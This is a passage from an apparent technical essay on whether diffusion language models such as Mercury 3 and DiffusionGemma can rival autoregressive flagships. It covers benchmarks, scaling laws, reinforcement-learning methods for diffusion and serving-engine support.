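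Inception reports that Mercury 3, released on 19 October, achieves results that match or beat those of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. A day after the release, Constantin (2026) noted in *Inception says its Mercury 3 model beats GPT-6 Luna* that the figures were the company's own and that no outside group had published a test. Independent confirmation still seemed to be missing on 26 November. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2* still recommended Mercury 2.5 as the newer release that day, which suggests that Artificial Analysis had not added Mercury 3.

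The nearest thing to outside evidence is a testimonial on Inception's launch page. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, gave Mercury 3 50 navigation tasks on live websites. Mercury 3 completed half of them, using about as many steps and tokens as a frontier model. TinyFish says this is significantly more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol completed, but the testimonial doesn't include Sol's score. With only 50 tasks, chance could move Mercury 3's result by 7 percentage points or so in either direction, and Inception chose which customers to quote. A proper test of Mercury 3 on web navigation would be useful, because this is agent work, where DiffusionGemma lost a lot.

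### The distance to the flagships on one index

Comparing all of these models with the flagships requires a common measure, but the Artificial Analysis index keeps changing. Design for Online's *Inception* listed an index score of 32.8 for Mercury 2 in June, and LLMBase's *Mercury 2* listed 21.4 in July, probably because the tests had become harder. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model architectures with their index scores, warns that differences between scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

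The best comparison uses scores from mid-2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.1 in June with scores for the leading models. The July figures for Mercury 2 and for DiffusionGemma, which LLMBase's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B* repeats, most likely come from the same version.

| Model | How it writes | Intelligence Index, probably all version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | autoregressive (inferred) | 60 |
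| Claude Opus 4.8 | autoregressive (inferred) | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | autoregressive (inferred) | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | autoregressive | 44 |
| Mercury 2 | diffusion | 21.4 |
| DiffusionGemma | diffusion | 13.5 |

Size explains part of this gap, because DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and uses only 3.85 billion for each token. But size can't explain all of it. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on the then-current version of the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum effort. Data, later training and reasoning length also affect scores, and Raschka points out that a gap on the index isn't enough to determine which design choice caused it.

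Large caches make diffusion most economically attractive for long contexts, but on LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, DiffusionGemma scored 14.3% and Mercury 2 36.3%. In the same independent testing, DiffusionGemma scored 66.9% on GPQA, about 6 points lower than Google measured.

Flagship models have improved since then. In mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon led version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*. Even if outside testers confirm all of Inception's claims about Mercury 3, it will only match the small models of autumn 2026.

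### What training a diffusion model costs

These gaps could close with scale. Developers forecast the return on a larger training run with a scaling law, often of the form

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

where *C* is the computation spent on training, *L* is the model's average error in predicting text, *E* is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and *A* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. If diffusion has the same *E* and *b* as autoregression but a larger *A*, it needs a fixed multiple of the computation to reach the same error, at every scale. If its *b* is smaller, the handicap grows with each generation of models. A single ratio measured at one size can't distinguish these cases.

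The best-known ratio, the factor of 64 from 2023, is out of date, and later estimates are between 16 and 20. *Continuous diffusion language models* adds that the figure of 64 was published when researchers judged a method almost entirely by how well it predicted text for a given training budget. They have since given more weight to the cost of running a model, so they more readily accept expensive training if the model is cheap to run.

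Even a factor of 16 is prohibitive for a flagship trained from scratch. A developer that spent $1 billion on diffusion training would get a model only as good as an autoregressive one trained for about $63 million. The true gap may be smaller, because researchers usually score a diffusion model by its evidence lower bound, which understates the probability the model assigns to a text. Some studies instead score the generated text with an autoregressive model, but this introduces that model's biases and, as Dieleman notes, is easy to game.

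In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte and colleagues (2025) trained discrete diffusion models of up to 10 billion parameters. With enough computation, models trained with masked and uniform noise reached similar error, but those using uniform noise did best with a larger network and less text than those using masked noise. The team found that diffusion models scale considerably differently from autoregressive models, so a developer can't simply reuse its existing method for choosing network size.

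Converting an existing model to diffusion avoids most of this expense. The conversion that produced DiffusionGemma took less than 10% of the tokens Google had used to train Gemma 4, so any developer with a finished flagship model could afford to try it. It is not known whether the loss in quality from conversion shrinks or grows as models get larger, since one conversion at one size is not enough to show a trend.

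Inception argues that "the scaling laws that drove progress in autoregressive models hold for diffusion too". According to its launch page, Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1 and scores about three times as high on standard benchmarks as the smallest Mercury 1. As evidence, Inception offers a chart of intelligence against model size and a table of benchmark results.

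That falls well short of a scaling law. To establish one, Inception would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, fit a curve to their errors, and show that it predicts the error of a larger model. Successive Mercury products presumably differ in their data and later training as well as size, so the chart can't isolate the effect of size. It also doesn't show how much computation an autoregressive model would have needed for the same scores. Mercury 2.5 weakens the claim, because Inception called it the largest diffusion language model ever trained, yet Artificial Analysis found it about level with Mercury 2. Mercury 3 does show that a diffusion model of this size can be trained and sold, which was in doubt two years ago.

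### When new text runs out

Diffusion has an advantage when a developer has plenty of computation but little training text. An autoregressive model repeats the same prediction tasks on every pass through a document, predicting the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. Diffusion training corrupts a different random selection of tokens on each pass, so the same document keeps providing new prediction tasks.

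In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times for a total of about 1.5 trillion tokens. It overtook an autoregressive model trained in the same way. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, found that repeating the training data helps an autoregressive model for about 4 passes and a diffusion model for up to about 100.

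Autoregressive models still perform better when trained on fresh text or with only a few passes over the same text. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that the computation diffusion models need to pull ahead grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of text, so a developer with ten times as much text would need about 150 times the computation. Frontier developers have trillions of tokens and can generate more with their existing models.

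Another objection is that the gain in data efficiency may not come from diffusion itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao et al., 2025) traced most of it to the random masking of the input. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its parameters small, gave similar gains. Both are standard ways to stop a network from memorising its data, and a developer can use them without changing how the model generates text. Dieleman lists data efficiency as something that may become more important in the longer term, which seems about right. It could matter sooner in narrow fields where text is scarce, but it is a weak reason to convert a flagship model to diffusion now.

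### Problems where each step needs the last

Some problems have to be solved in sequence, which may limit diffusion models however much scale and data they have, because their speed comes from generating tokens in parallel. The main question is how many denoising steps such a problem needs.

Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and someone makes 256 swaps, each between two of the cups. An autoregressive model could track the ball by writing its position after every swap. Alternatively, a model could combine each pair of consecutive swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, leaving 128 rearrangements, then combine those into 64, and so on. After eight rounds, one rearrangement is left, and it gives the ball's final position. A diffusion model can do all the combining within a round at the same time.

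*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that, for idealised networks, masked diffusion is equivalent in power to a transformer that runs its layers repeatedly over the problem plus some blank working space. It also proves that masked diffusion models can solve every problem that an autoregressive transformer can solve with a chain of thought, and that they need fewer sequential steps for some classes of problem. These classes include every task that can be done by reading a text once with a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the ball.

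The theorem is encouraging about diffusion models' ability but more ambiguous about their speed. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that many problems can't be regrouped in this way. One example is working out what an arbitrary program does, since each instruction may depend on the result of the last. On such problems, a diffusion model can imitate a chain of thought, but it needs about as many steps as the chain has. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

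*Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) finds a more serious limitation, which depends on how quality is measured. Masked diffusion needs only a fixed number of steps, however long the text, if the measure is average prediction quality per token, but if the whole text has to be correct, the number of steps must in the worst case grow in proportion to its length, which removes the speed advantage. If one token in a thousand is wrong, the average hardly changes, but a chain of thought of 6,445 tokens, DiffusionGemma's average on AIME, would be free of errors only about once in 630 attempts. Real chains of thought can tolerate some errors, because a model can correct them later.

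Whether diffusion stays faster in practice depends on how densely the dependent results are packed into the text. Much of a chain of thought consists of connecting words, copied expressions and restatements, which a model can fill in together once it has the key result. Google's timing of 13.56 milliseconds per pass allows a rough estimate, made here on the assumption that each denoising step settles one dependent result:

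| Tokens per dependent result | Denoising steps per canvas | Tokens per forward pass | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 3.9 | 290 |
| 8 | 32 | 7.8 | 570 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.1 | 1,110 |
| 32 | 8 | 28.4 | 2,100 |

Gemma 4 would reach about 640 tokens per second with a drafter as effective as the one for Kimi K3. Diffusion would lose its lead over such a drafter once the text contained a dependent result about every nine tokens. Dense algebra might come close to that rate, but ordinary explanation would not. This estimate assumes that each dependent result needs its own pass, which is somewhat pessimistic because one pass through a deep network can often work out several easy results at once.

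DiffusionGemma averaged 12.6 steps per canvas on AIME, which seems to meet this standard comfortably but doesn't show that the model did all the necessary work. It makes about 390 passes per AIME problem, where an autoregressive model writing as much would make more than 6,000, and it loses 19 points. The loss could occur because the model accepts a block before working through every dependent step, or because it writes too little. A test that varied the number of dependent steps while holding answer length fixed would separate the two explanations.

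### Problems that suit any order

Other problems are harder to solve from left to right. In a Sudoku, the first cell that can be deduced from the clues may be anywhere in the grid, but an autoregressive model that writes out the solution directly has to start at the top left. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025), masked diffusion models solved fewer than 7% of Sudoku puzzles when they filled the cells in random order, and about 90% when they chose the cells they predicted with the most confidence. With the second method, they outperformed autoregressive models with seven times as many parameters, even those trained to fill the cells in a good order.

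DiffusionGemma needed fine-tuning to solve Sudoku. At first it solved none of Google's puzzles and used 40.7 denoising steps on average. Google then fine-tuned it on puzzles with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Accuracy rose to 84.4%, and the average number of steps fell to 10.7.

Filling a gap in the middle of a text is a more useful case, because programmers do it whenever they edit code. Diffusion suits this task, but OpenAI's *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) showed that an autoregressive model can also learn it if the middle section of some training documents is moved to the end. Diffusion also suits rigid formats. In Google's examples of extracting data into JSON and correcting a Python program, DiffusionGemma finished in two or three steps, which is a gain in speed, not quality.

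A chain of thought removes much of diffusion models' remaining advantage on hard problems. An autoregressive model that reasons before answering doesn't have to fill in a Sudoku from the top left. It can write its deductions in whatever order it finds them, then copy out the grid at the end.

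## Reinforcement learning for diffusion models

Flagship models acquire much of their reasoning ability through reinforcement learning. The model writes many rollouts (complete outputs), software scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can check most of the tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Raising a rollout's probability in a controlled way requires computing that probability. Autoregressive models can do this exactly in one pass, but diffusion models can't, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

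This problem could matter more to the forecast than the quality gap measured so far. Google's converted Gemma lost about 8 points, and more training might recover some of them. But if reinforcement learning improved diffusion models more slowly than autoregressive ones, a developer that switched would fall further behind with every release.

### The probability that training needs

Let π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *q*) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes output *y* in response to prompt *q*, and let *R*(*q*, *y*) be the reward for that output. Training tries to maximise the average reward:

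$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[R(q, y)\right]$$

The gradient of *J* is the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\left[R(q, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q)\right]$$

For each rollout, the software moves the weights so as to raise the rollout's log-probability, in proportion to its reward.

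*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO compares several rollouts for the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. Training then encourages the right answers and discourages the wrong ones.

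Because rollouts take a long time to generate, the software usually makes several updates from one batch. After the first update, the weights are no longer the ones that wrote the rollouts. The software corrects for this with the ratio ρ of the new probability to the old one, and maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

where *A* is the advantage. (The full objective also has a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.) With ε set to 0.2, a typical value, the clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the model gains nothing by changing a rollout's probability much further in one batch.

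Computing these ratios takes little compute with an autoregressive model. Its earlier tokens never depend on later ones, so one pass over the finished text gives every next-token probability, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole text.

A diffusion model could have reached the same text by many denoising paths, and its true probability is the sum over all of them:

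$$\pi_\theta(y \mid q) = \sum_{z \text{ ending in } y} \pi_\theta(z \mid q)$$

A masked model that fills one position at a time can generate a 10-token answer in about 3.6 million possible orders. For 256 tokens, the number of orders has 507 digits. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) avoids summing over these orders.

To estimate the probability the model assigns to an answer, the software blanks a random share of the answer, checks how well the network predicts the missing tokens, scales the result up to the full length, and ideally averages over many random choices. Each choice takes a pass through the network, so in practice the software uses only a few.

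Averaging over only a few random choices of which tokens to blank gives a very noisy estimate of an answer's log-probability. Suppose that with a tenth of a 256-token answer blank, the network predicts each missing token almost with certainty, and the average log-probability per missing token is −0.02. Multiplying by 256 gives an estimate of about −5 for the whole answer. With nine tenths blank, the network has little context and the average might be −1, which gives an estimate of −256 for the same answer and the same weights.

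### How noise distorts the ratio

The ratio is the exponential of a difference between two log-probabilities, so small errors in them become large errors in the ratio. Suppose an update raises a rollout's true log-probability from −100.0 to −99.9, and each estimate is off by 1, an error of about 1%:

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −100.0 | −99.9 | 1.11 |
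| First estimate too low, second too high | −101.0 | −98.9 | 8.17 |
| First estimate too high, second too low | −99.0 | −100.9 | 0.15 |

These errors don't cancel out over many rollouts, because clipping affects right and wrong answers differently. For a right answer, clipping removes the update when the ratio is 8.17, because the rollout's probability seems to have risen enough already. A ratio of 0.15 shrinks the update to about a seventh of its proper size. Either way, the model learns almost nothing from the success. For a wrong answer, the objective clips only ratios below 0.8, so a ratio of 8.17 makes the penalty more than seven times too strong.

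Developers can cancel much of the error by scoring the old and new weights on copies of the answer with the same tokens blanked out. They can also divide the difference in log-probability by the answer's length, which keeps the ratio close to 1. But the error is still up to 20 times as large as the real change, so the update often points the wrong way.

Longer outputs increase the error. DiffusionGemma's average answer on AIME fills at least 26 canvases. If the errors on different canvases are independent, their sum is about five times as noisy as the error on a single canvas. Most published methods have worked with text that would fill one or two canvases.

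### Estimating from the finished answer

Most of these methods have been tested on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, with outputs of 256 or 512 tokens. The usual tasks are GSM8K, MATH-500, 4×4 Sudoku, and Countdown, in which the model combines three given numbers to reach a target.

d1 uses the simplest estimate of an answer's probability. It blanks the whole answer, runs the network once and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This treats the tokens as independent, so it would rate "she sell" as likely as "she sells". *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths* (Singh and Belilovsky, 2026) lists d1 at 81.1% on GSM8K, up from 79.2% before reinforcement learning, and at 32.0% on Countdown, up from 24.2%.

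Dropping the ratio removes the worst amplification of errors. wd1 multiplies an estimate of each rollout's log-likelihood by a weight based on its advantage, so a 1% error in the estimate stays at 1%. When Singh and Belilovsky reran wd1 using the original code, it reached 84.4% on GSM8K and 60.9% on Countdown, but raised the Sudoku score only from 26.9% to 32.1%.

Wrong answers pose a separate problem because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the true log-probability. Raising the bound for a right answer raises the minimum value the true log-probability can take, but lowering it for a wrong answer doesn't necessarily lower the true value. For example, if the true value is −100 and the bound is −110, training can push the bound down to −130 and leave the true value at −100, which makes the bound less accurate and the wrong answer no less likely.

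SPG (sandwiched policy gradient) solves this with an upper bound, a quantity that is never below the true log-probability. If training pushes an upper bound from −95 down to −120, the true value must be −120 or lower. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that SPG selects the lower or the upper bound according to the sign of the advantage, and blanks tokens in blocks to steady the estimates. SPG's reported score on GSM8K is 86.1%, and its 94.0% on Sudoku is almost three times the scores of d1 and wd1.

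GDPO also relies on the ELBO but focuses on reducing the noise in the estimate. One way is to spread the shares of blanks evenly between 0 and 1. Four random draws might all exceed 0.6, whereas one draw from each quarter of the range always includes easy and hard cases. AGRPO, which scores individual denoising steps, spreads its samples in a similar way. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (Raajesh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO raised LLaDA's scores on two programming benchmarks, from 35.5% to 39.6% on HumanEval and from 41.2% to 50.6% on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems.

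### Scoring the path the model took

Even an exact ELBO would describe the wrong process, because it assumes that tokens appear in random order, whereas the sampler generates rollouts by accepting the most confident tokens first. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, call this a mismatch between the sampler and the learner and warn that it can degrade training.

The software can instead record the path that the model actually followed and train on that. The average reward is the same whether one averages over finished texts or over paths, so the gradient can use the probability of a single path *z*:

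$$\log \pi_\theta(z \mid q) = \sum_{k=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(z^k \mid z^{k-1}, q)$$

Each term describes one denoising step, and the software can compute it exactly, but each step needs its own pass. Scoring a rollout that took 128 steps therefore takes 128 passes, while scoring an autoregressive rollout takes one.

The d2 method uses fewer passes by merging neighbouring steps into segments and treating all the tokens in a segment as if they appeared together. This reintroduces a little of the independence error. TraceRL also learns from the decoding path, and it gives more local feedback within a rollout than a single final score can.

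At each step, the model decides which tokens to write and which positions to keep. Most earlier methods trained only the first decision. Raajesh and colleagues also train the second, which determines the order in which the model reveals tokens. Their method samples positions at random, favouring those where the model is more confident, so that each choice has a probability that training can raise or lower. They divided the 128 steps into 32 segments and scored 12 of them. Compared with merging alone, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 85.9% on GSM8K and from 39.1% to 42.2% on MATH-500.

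PACT, the method that Singh and Belilovsky published in October 2026, addresses the fact that one reward at the end can't show which steps helped. A small added network learns to predict, from a half-finished answer *x*, how much reward the finished answer will earn. Call this prediction *f*(*x*). For each scored step, training reduces

$$\left(\sum_{i \in S} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x)} - \left[f(x') - f(x)\right]\right)^2$$

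Here *S* is the set of positions that the step filled, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the token at position *i*, *x*′ is the answer after the step, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model. If a step raised the chance of success, the formula trains the model to make that step more likely than the original model would. If the step didn't change the chance of success, it stays as likely as it was under the original model. A second term ties *f* to the rewards the rollouts earned.

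This method gave the best average in their comparison. The table shows how many percentage points each approach added to LLaDA-8B-Instruct's scores with 256-token outputs. It lists gains rather than final scores because the papers prompt the model differently, so its starting scores differ.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 5.6 | Singh and Belilovsky |
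| wd1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 36.7 | 5.2 | Singh and Belilovsky (rerun) |
| SPG | 6.9 | 7.6 | 46.5 | 67.1 | Singh and Belilovsky |
| GDPO | 5.6 | 7.2 | not given | not given | Raajesh and colleagues |
| TraceRL | 3.6 | 3.2 | 30.9 | 18.9 | Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) |
| d2 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 32.9 | 69.4 | Khandelwal and Gupta |
| PACT | 9.9 | 12.0 | 55.7 | 72.6 | Singh and Belilovsky |

The largest gains are on the two puzzles, which are narrow tasks that the model could barely do at first. The gains on mathematics are much smaller, and LLaDA still fails more than half of the MATH-500 problems after training with the best of these methods.

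### Whether free ordering harms exploration

All of these repairs preserve a diffusion model's ability to fill in tokens in any order. Ni and colleagues argue that this flexibility makes reinforcement learning less effective.

Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model sometimes finds. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, a group of eight rollouts has about a one-in-three chance of containing a success. At 0.5%, the chance is about 4%, so most groups provide no training signal. Ni and colleagues therefore measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is right. They tested three diffusion models both in their normal mode, which generates confident tokens first, and restricted to generating from left to right.

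On a single attempt, free order was competitive with left-to-right order and often better. With more attempts, models restricted to left-to-right order did better on mathematics and programming. After 1,024 attempts per problem on HumanEval, LLaDA had solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. Larger blocks, which let the model choose among more positions, also lowered pass@k.

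The proposed cause is how the model handles words such as "therefore", "since" and "thus". The next part of an argument often depends on such a word, and the model is typically uncertain which one to use. A left-to-right model has to choose one before continuing, so different attempts branch into different arguments. A model that starts with the tokens it is most confident about leaves the connective blank and writes the easier text after it. By the time it fills in the connective, the later text already determines which word fits. When the model could fill in tokens in any order, its uncertainty at these words was much lower, although its average uncertainty over all tokens was about the same.

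Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA with ordinary GRPO by having it generate rollouts from left to right. The model kept its bidirectional attention and could still decode in parallel after training. Their method, JustGRPO, does not estimate the ELBO, and the trained model scored 89.1% on GSM8K and 45.1% on MATH-500.

JustGRPO generates tokens in order but loses much of the efficiency this normally brings. The network attends to blanks as well as words, so filling in one token changes the computation at every other position, and an exact score for a 256-token answer needs up to 256 passes. *FORKGRPO* (Jia, Zhou et al., 2026) builds on JustGRPO and reduces this computation by training on only some of the positions. It also restarts rollouts from uncertain points partway through an answer, so the model tries several continuations of the same opening. The full method beat JustGRPO by an average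 of 0.75 points on four benchmarks. A faster version trained 2.49 times as quickly as the full method and still reached 90.3% on GSM8K.

Other groups' results weaken the case against free ordering. PACT, which lets the model choose its order within blocks of 32 tokens, also reached 89.1% on GSM8K. Singh and Belilovsky varied the order during training from almost fully confidence-based to almost random and found little effect on accuracy. Explicitly training the order lowered their GSM8K score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while Raajesh and colleagues found that it helped. Both effects are small enough that chance or differences in method could explain the conflict.

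The argument also applies less clearly to tasks where the best order is unknown in advance. Masked models do well at Sudoku because they can start with the easiest cell, and Ni and colleagues limit their claim to general reasoning such as mathematics and programming. The argument may also apply less to DiffusionGemma, because it can revise a connective while the canvas is still open and tends to settle tokens roughly in reading order, but nobody in this debate has tested a model of that kind.

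The most useful finding for developers is that a model can generate tokens in a different order in deployment than it did in training. If this holds for large models, a company could keep a familiar training method and still offer parallel decoding.

### DiffusionGemma's second stage

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a stage that combined reinforcement learning with sampler distillation in a loop where the current model is its own teacher. The model generates rollouts with a high limit on denoising steps, which gives its best quality, and software scores them. A single update then makes high-reward outputs more likely and trains the model to produce them in fewer steps.

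The two aims reinforce each other. As training makes the predictions more certain, the rule that stops denoising early takes effect sooner, so the teacher's own rollouts become shorter. The next updates start from these shorter rollouts and compress them further. Google found it worthwhile to continue training after the average reward levelled off, because the model was still getting faster.

This stage produced the 10-point gain in quality and the fourfold rise in tokens per forward pass mentioned earlier. It also largely eliminated the first-stage model's tendency to repeat itself when it had few steps. The model had assigned very high confidence to these repetitions, so the software stopped early and the model seemed faster than it was.

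DiffusionGemma is the strongest published evidence that reinforcement learning can work on a diffusion model of useful size. It has three times as many parameters as LLaDA-8B, and its training tasks came from an adapted version of the mixture Google had used for Gemma 4. The tasks covered helpfulness, mathematics, programming and instruction following, with thinking turned on and off. The finished model also produced long outputs, averaging 11,622 tokens on Codeforces.

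But pursuing speed worked against better reasoning. Reinforcement learning tends to make autoregressive models think for longer, which helps them on hard problems. Google's second stage shortened the outputs instead, and the company acknowledges that this gave up some capability. Lowering the model's uncertainty also leaves later rounds with less variety to explore, the same danger Ni and colleagues describe.

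A developer that wanted a flagship diffusion model could reverse these priorities by first training for reward, with many steps and long outputs, and then compressing the result. Rollouts would be slow, because the first-stage model finished only about 5 tokens per pass.

### How far this is from training a flagship

The academic experiments are tiny by comparison. PACT's training run used 900 batches of 128 rollouts, with up to 256 tokens per rollout, on 16 H100 GPUs. This took 165 GPU-hours per task and generated at most 29.5 million tokens. DiffusionGemma would generate about as many tokens solving 2,500 Codeforces problems once each.

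Experiments with short outputs also leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is assigning credit over long tasks. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions and receive a single reward at the end. Training a diffusion model then requires dividing that reward among the denoising steps within each action as well as among the actions. Khandelwal and Gupta study a small version of this problem, with answers that fit into 256 or 512 tokens. Their method, CAPR, records which tokens have settled and which keep changing, and trains a small network to divide the final reward among the blocks of an answer. It reached 93.0% on Sudoku, about the same as the best method that explores a tree of alternatives, with less than a third of the computation per step. On a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, it raised Sudoku accuracy from 12.7% to 84.8%, but GSM8K accuracy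 only from 71.8% to 79.4%.

Google's second stage evidently did not restore the agent skills that DiffusionGemma lost in the conversion. Google doesn't list agent tasks among the main targets of that stage, so a developer that trained directly on such tasks might do much better.

Training can also stall when the model rarely succeeds at the start. Lee and colleagues found that LLaDA seldom solved a Sudoku without worked examples in the prompt, and the methods they tested that learn only from the model's own rollouts stayed below 30% accuracy. Adding solutions from a stronger autoregressive model raised this to about 90%. The added solutions had to be close to 256 tokens long to help much, and training collapsed when the researchers averaged the rewards of both kinds of rollout together. Autoregressive models also learn little when they never succeed, but the problem matters more for models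 that start out weaker.

Different groups get different results from the same methods:

| Result (outputs of 256 tokens) | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| SPG on GSM8K | 86.1% (its authors) | 83.9% (Raajesh and colleagues, rerun) |
| d2 on GSM8K | 83.3% (Raajesh and colleagues) | 81.1% (Khandelwal and Gupta) |
| wd1 on Countdown | 51.2% (Khandelwal and Gupta) | 60.9% (Singh and Belilovsky, rerun) |
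| AGRPO on Countdown | 79.7% (its author) | 42.2% (Singh and Belilovsky, rerun) |

Differences in prompts and training length explain some of this. The AGRPO gap is harder to explain, because Singh and Belilovsky used its author's released code, and an earlier version of the AGRPO paper had reported 40.0%. They also evaluated both their own model and the rerun methods every 25 batches and reported the best test score for each, which inflates the results. They note that several other groups do this too. A lead of 2 or 3 points on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another. The large gains on Countdown and Sudoku are more convincing, because several groups have found them with different methods.

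Published methods may lag behind what companies do privately, since Mercury 2 scores far higher on AIME than LLaDA-8B does after reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether diffusion models would keep improving with as much reinforcement learning as flagship models receive.

### Cheaper rollouts

Faster rollouts could give diffusion an advantage, because a developer could use the time saved to run more of them, which might compensate for noisier updates. The advantage should grow during training in a scheme like Google's, because the model needs fewer steps as it improves. Researchers can also share computation between rollouts. CAPR runs the first half of the denoising once and then branches into two answers, which reduces the computation per answer by a quarter.

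Scoring the rollouts uses up some of the time that parallel generation saves. PACT takes 41.3 seconds per batch and AGRPO takes 37.5, and both need repeated passes through the network for every rollout. JustGRPO trains from left to right, so it does not generate in parallel during rollouts. Developers of autoregressive models can speed up their rollouts with speculative decoding, as DeepSeek does, and still have exact probabilities.

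A developer may not need to solve the likelihood problem if it does the reinforcement learning first and then converts the model to diffusion. Google did much the same with DiffusionGemma, which kept a good part of Gemma 4's reasoning ability but scored 19 points lower on AIME. The developer would still have to build a complete autoregressive flagship first, and customers who wanted the best answers would prefer that original model unless conversion became almost lossless.

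## Tools, hardware and habits built around left-to-right models

A developer that moved its flagship model to diffusion would have to change more than the weights, because the software that runs the model, the features customers call and the systems that train it were all built around models that finish one token per pass. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of this software private, so the evidence comes mainly from open-source programs. Engineers got DiffusionGemma running in those programs with little new code, but support for token probabilities, guaranteed output formats and reinforcement learning has taken more work and still lags behind.

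### Serving engines and chips

A serving engine loads the model, gathers users' requests into batches and schedules each forward pass. With an autoregressive model, every request in the batch gains one token per pass. With DiffusionGemma, a request typically goes about 12 passes without gaining any and then gains 256 at once.

vLLM already had a way to handle uneven passes, because speculative decoding proposes several tokens and may reject some of them. The vLLM and Google DeepMind teams therefore made the engine treat the whole canvas as a draft. After each denoising step, the sampler reports that it has rejected all 256 tokens, so the engine leaves the request where it is and schedules the same block again. Once the block has settled, the sampler reports 256 accepted tokens and the engine moves on. Speculative decoding always yields at least one token per pass, so the teams had to add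 support for a pass that yields none, but they could leave the scheduler alone.

Attention needed deeper changes. vLLM used to apply one kind of attention to a whole batch. Now one request may need two-way attention for denoising while another needs causal attention to store a finished block. The teams changed two of the engine's attention programs to read a separate setting for each request. Their announcement thanks 15 people by name, a small group by the standards of frontier AI companies.

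SGLang, the other widely used engine for data centres, instead adapted its existing method for processing long prompts. *Power Up Diffusion LLMs* (2025), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, explains that the engine already split long prompts into chunks of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and processed each chunk in one pass. SGLang treats a diffusion block as a very short chunk. The main change was to let many blocks share a pass, because a 32-token block, unlike a normal chunk, is too short to fill the processor by itself.

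Support on personal computers came more slowly. *Support diffusion models* (am17an, 2025) added basic diffusion to llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, but it limited contexts to 2,048 tokens and did the sampling on the slower central processor. When DiffusionGemma came out eleven months later, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag promised official llama.cpp support soon. In the meantime, Unsloth's *diffusiongemma 26B A4B it GGUF* told users to build a special branch, because the standard programs could not generate text from the model. The delay affected the people who gain most from diffusion, but it matters little for flagship models.

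Software that can run a diffusion model may still run it badly. SGLang lists DiffusionGemma at 95.4% on GSM8K and 92.7% on HumanEval, almost the same as Google's own figures without thinking. On AIME 2026, however, it lists 10.0%, while Google measured 50.8% without thinking and 69.1% with it. The weights are the same, so the difference must come from the settings or the software. A limit on answer length could produce this pattern, because AIME solutions are much longer.

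Chips are less of an obstacle than software. Diffusion runs on ordinary graphics processors, and tuning the software for a particular chip makes it faster. Shen and colleagues optimised the attention, expert and sampling code for Nvidia's GB300 and reached 2,375 tokens per second with the standard DiffusionGemma procedure, counting only denoising time. Contracts may hold developers back more than chips do, since OpenAI has committed to Cerebras wafers, on which diffusion probably has less of an advantage.

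### How diffusion got its cache back

Without a cache, a diffusion model with two-way attention over the whole text has to recompute every position at every step. For a 4,096-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer, that means 5,120 positions per step.

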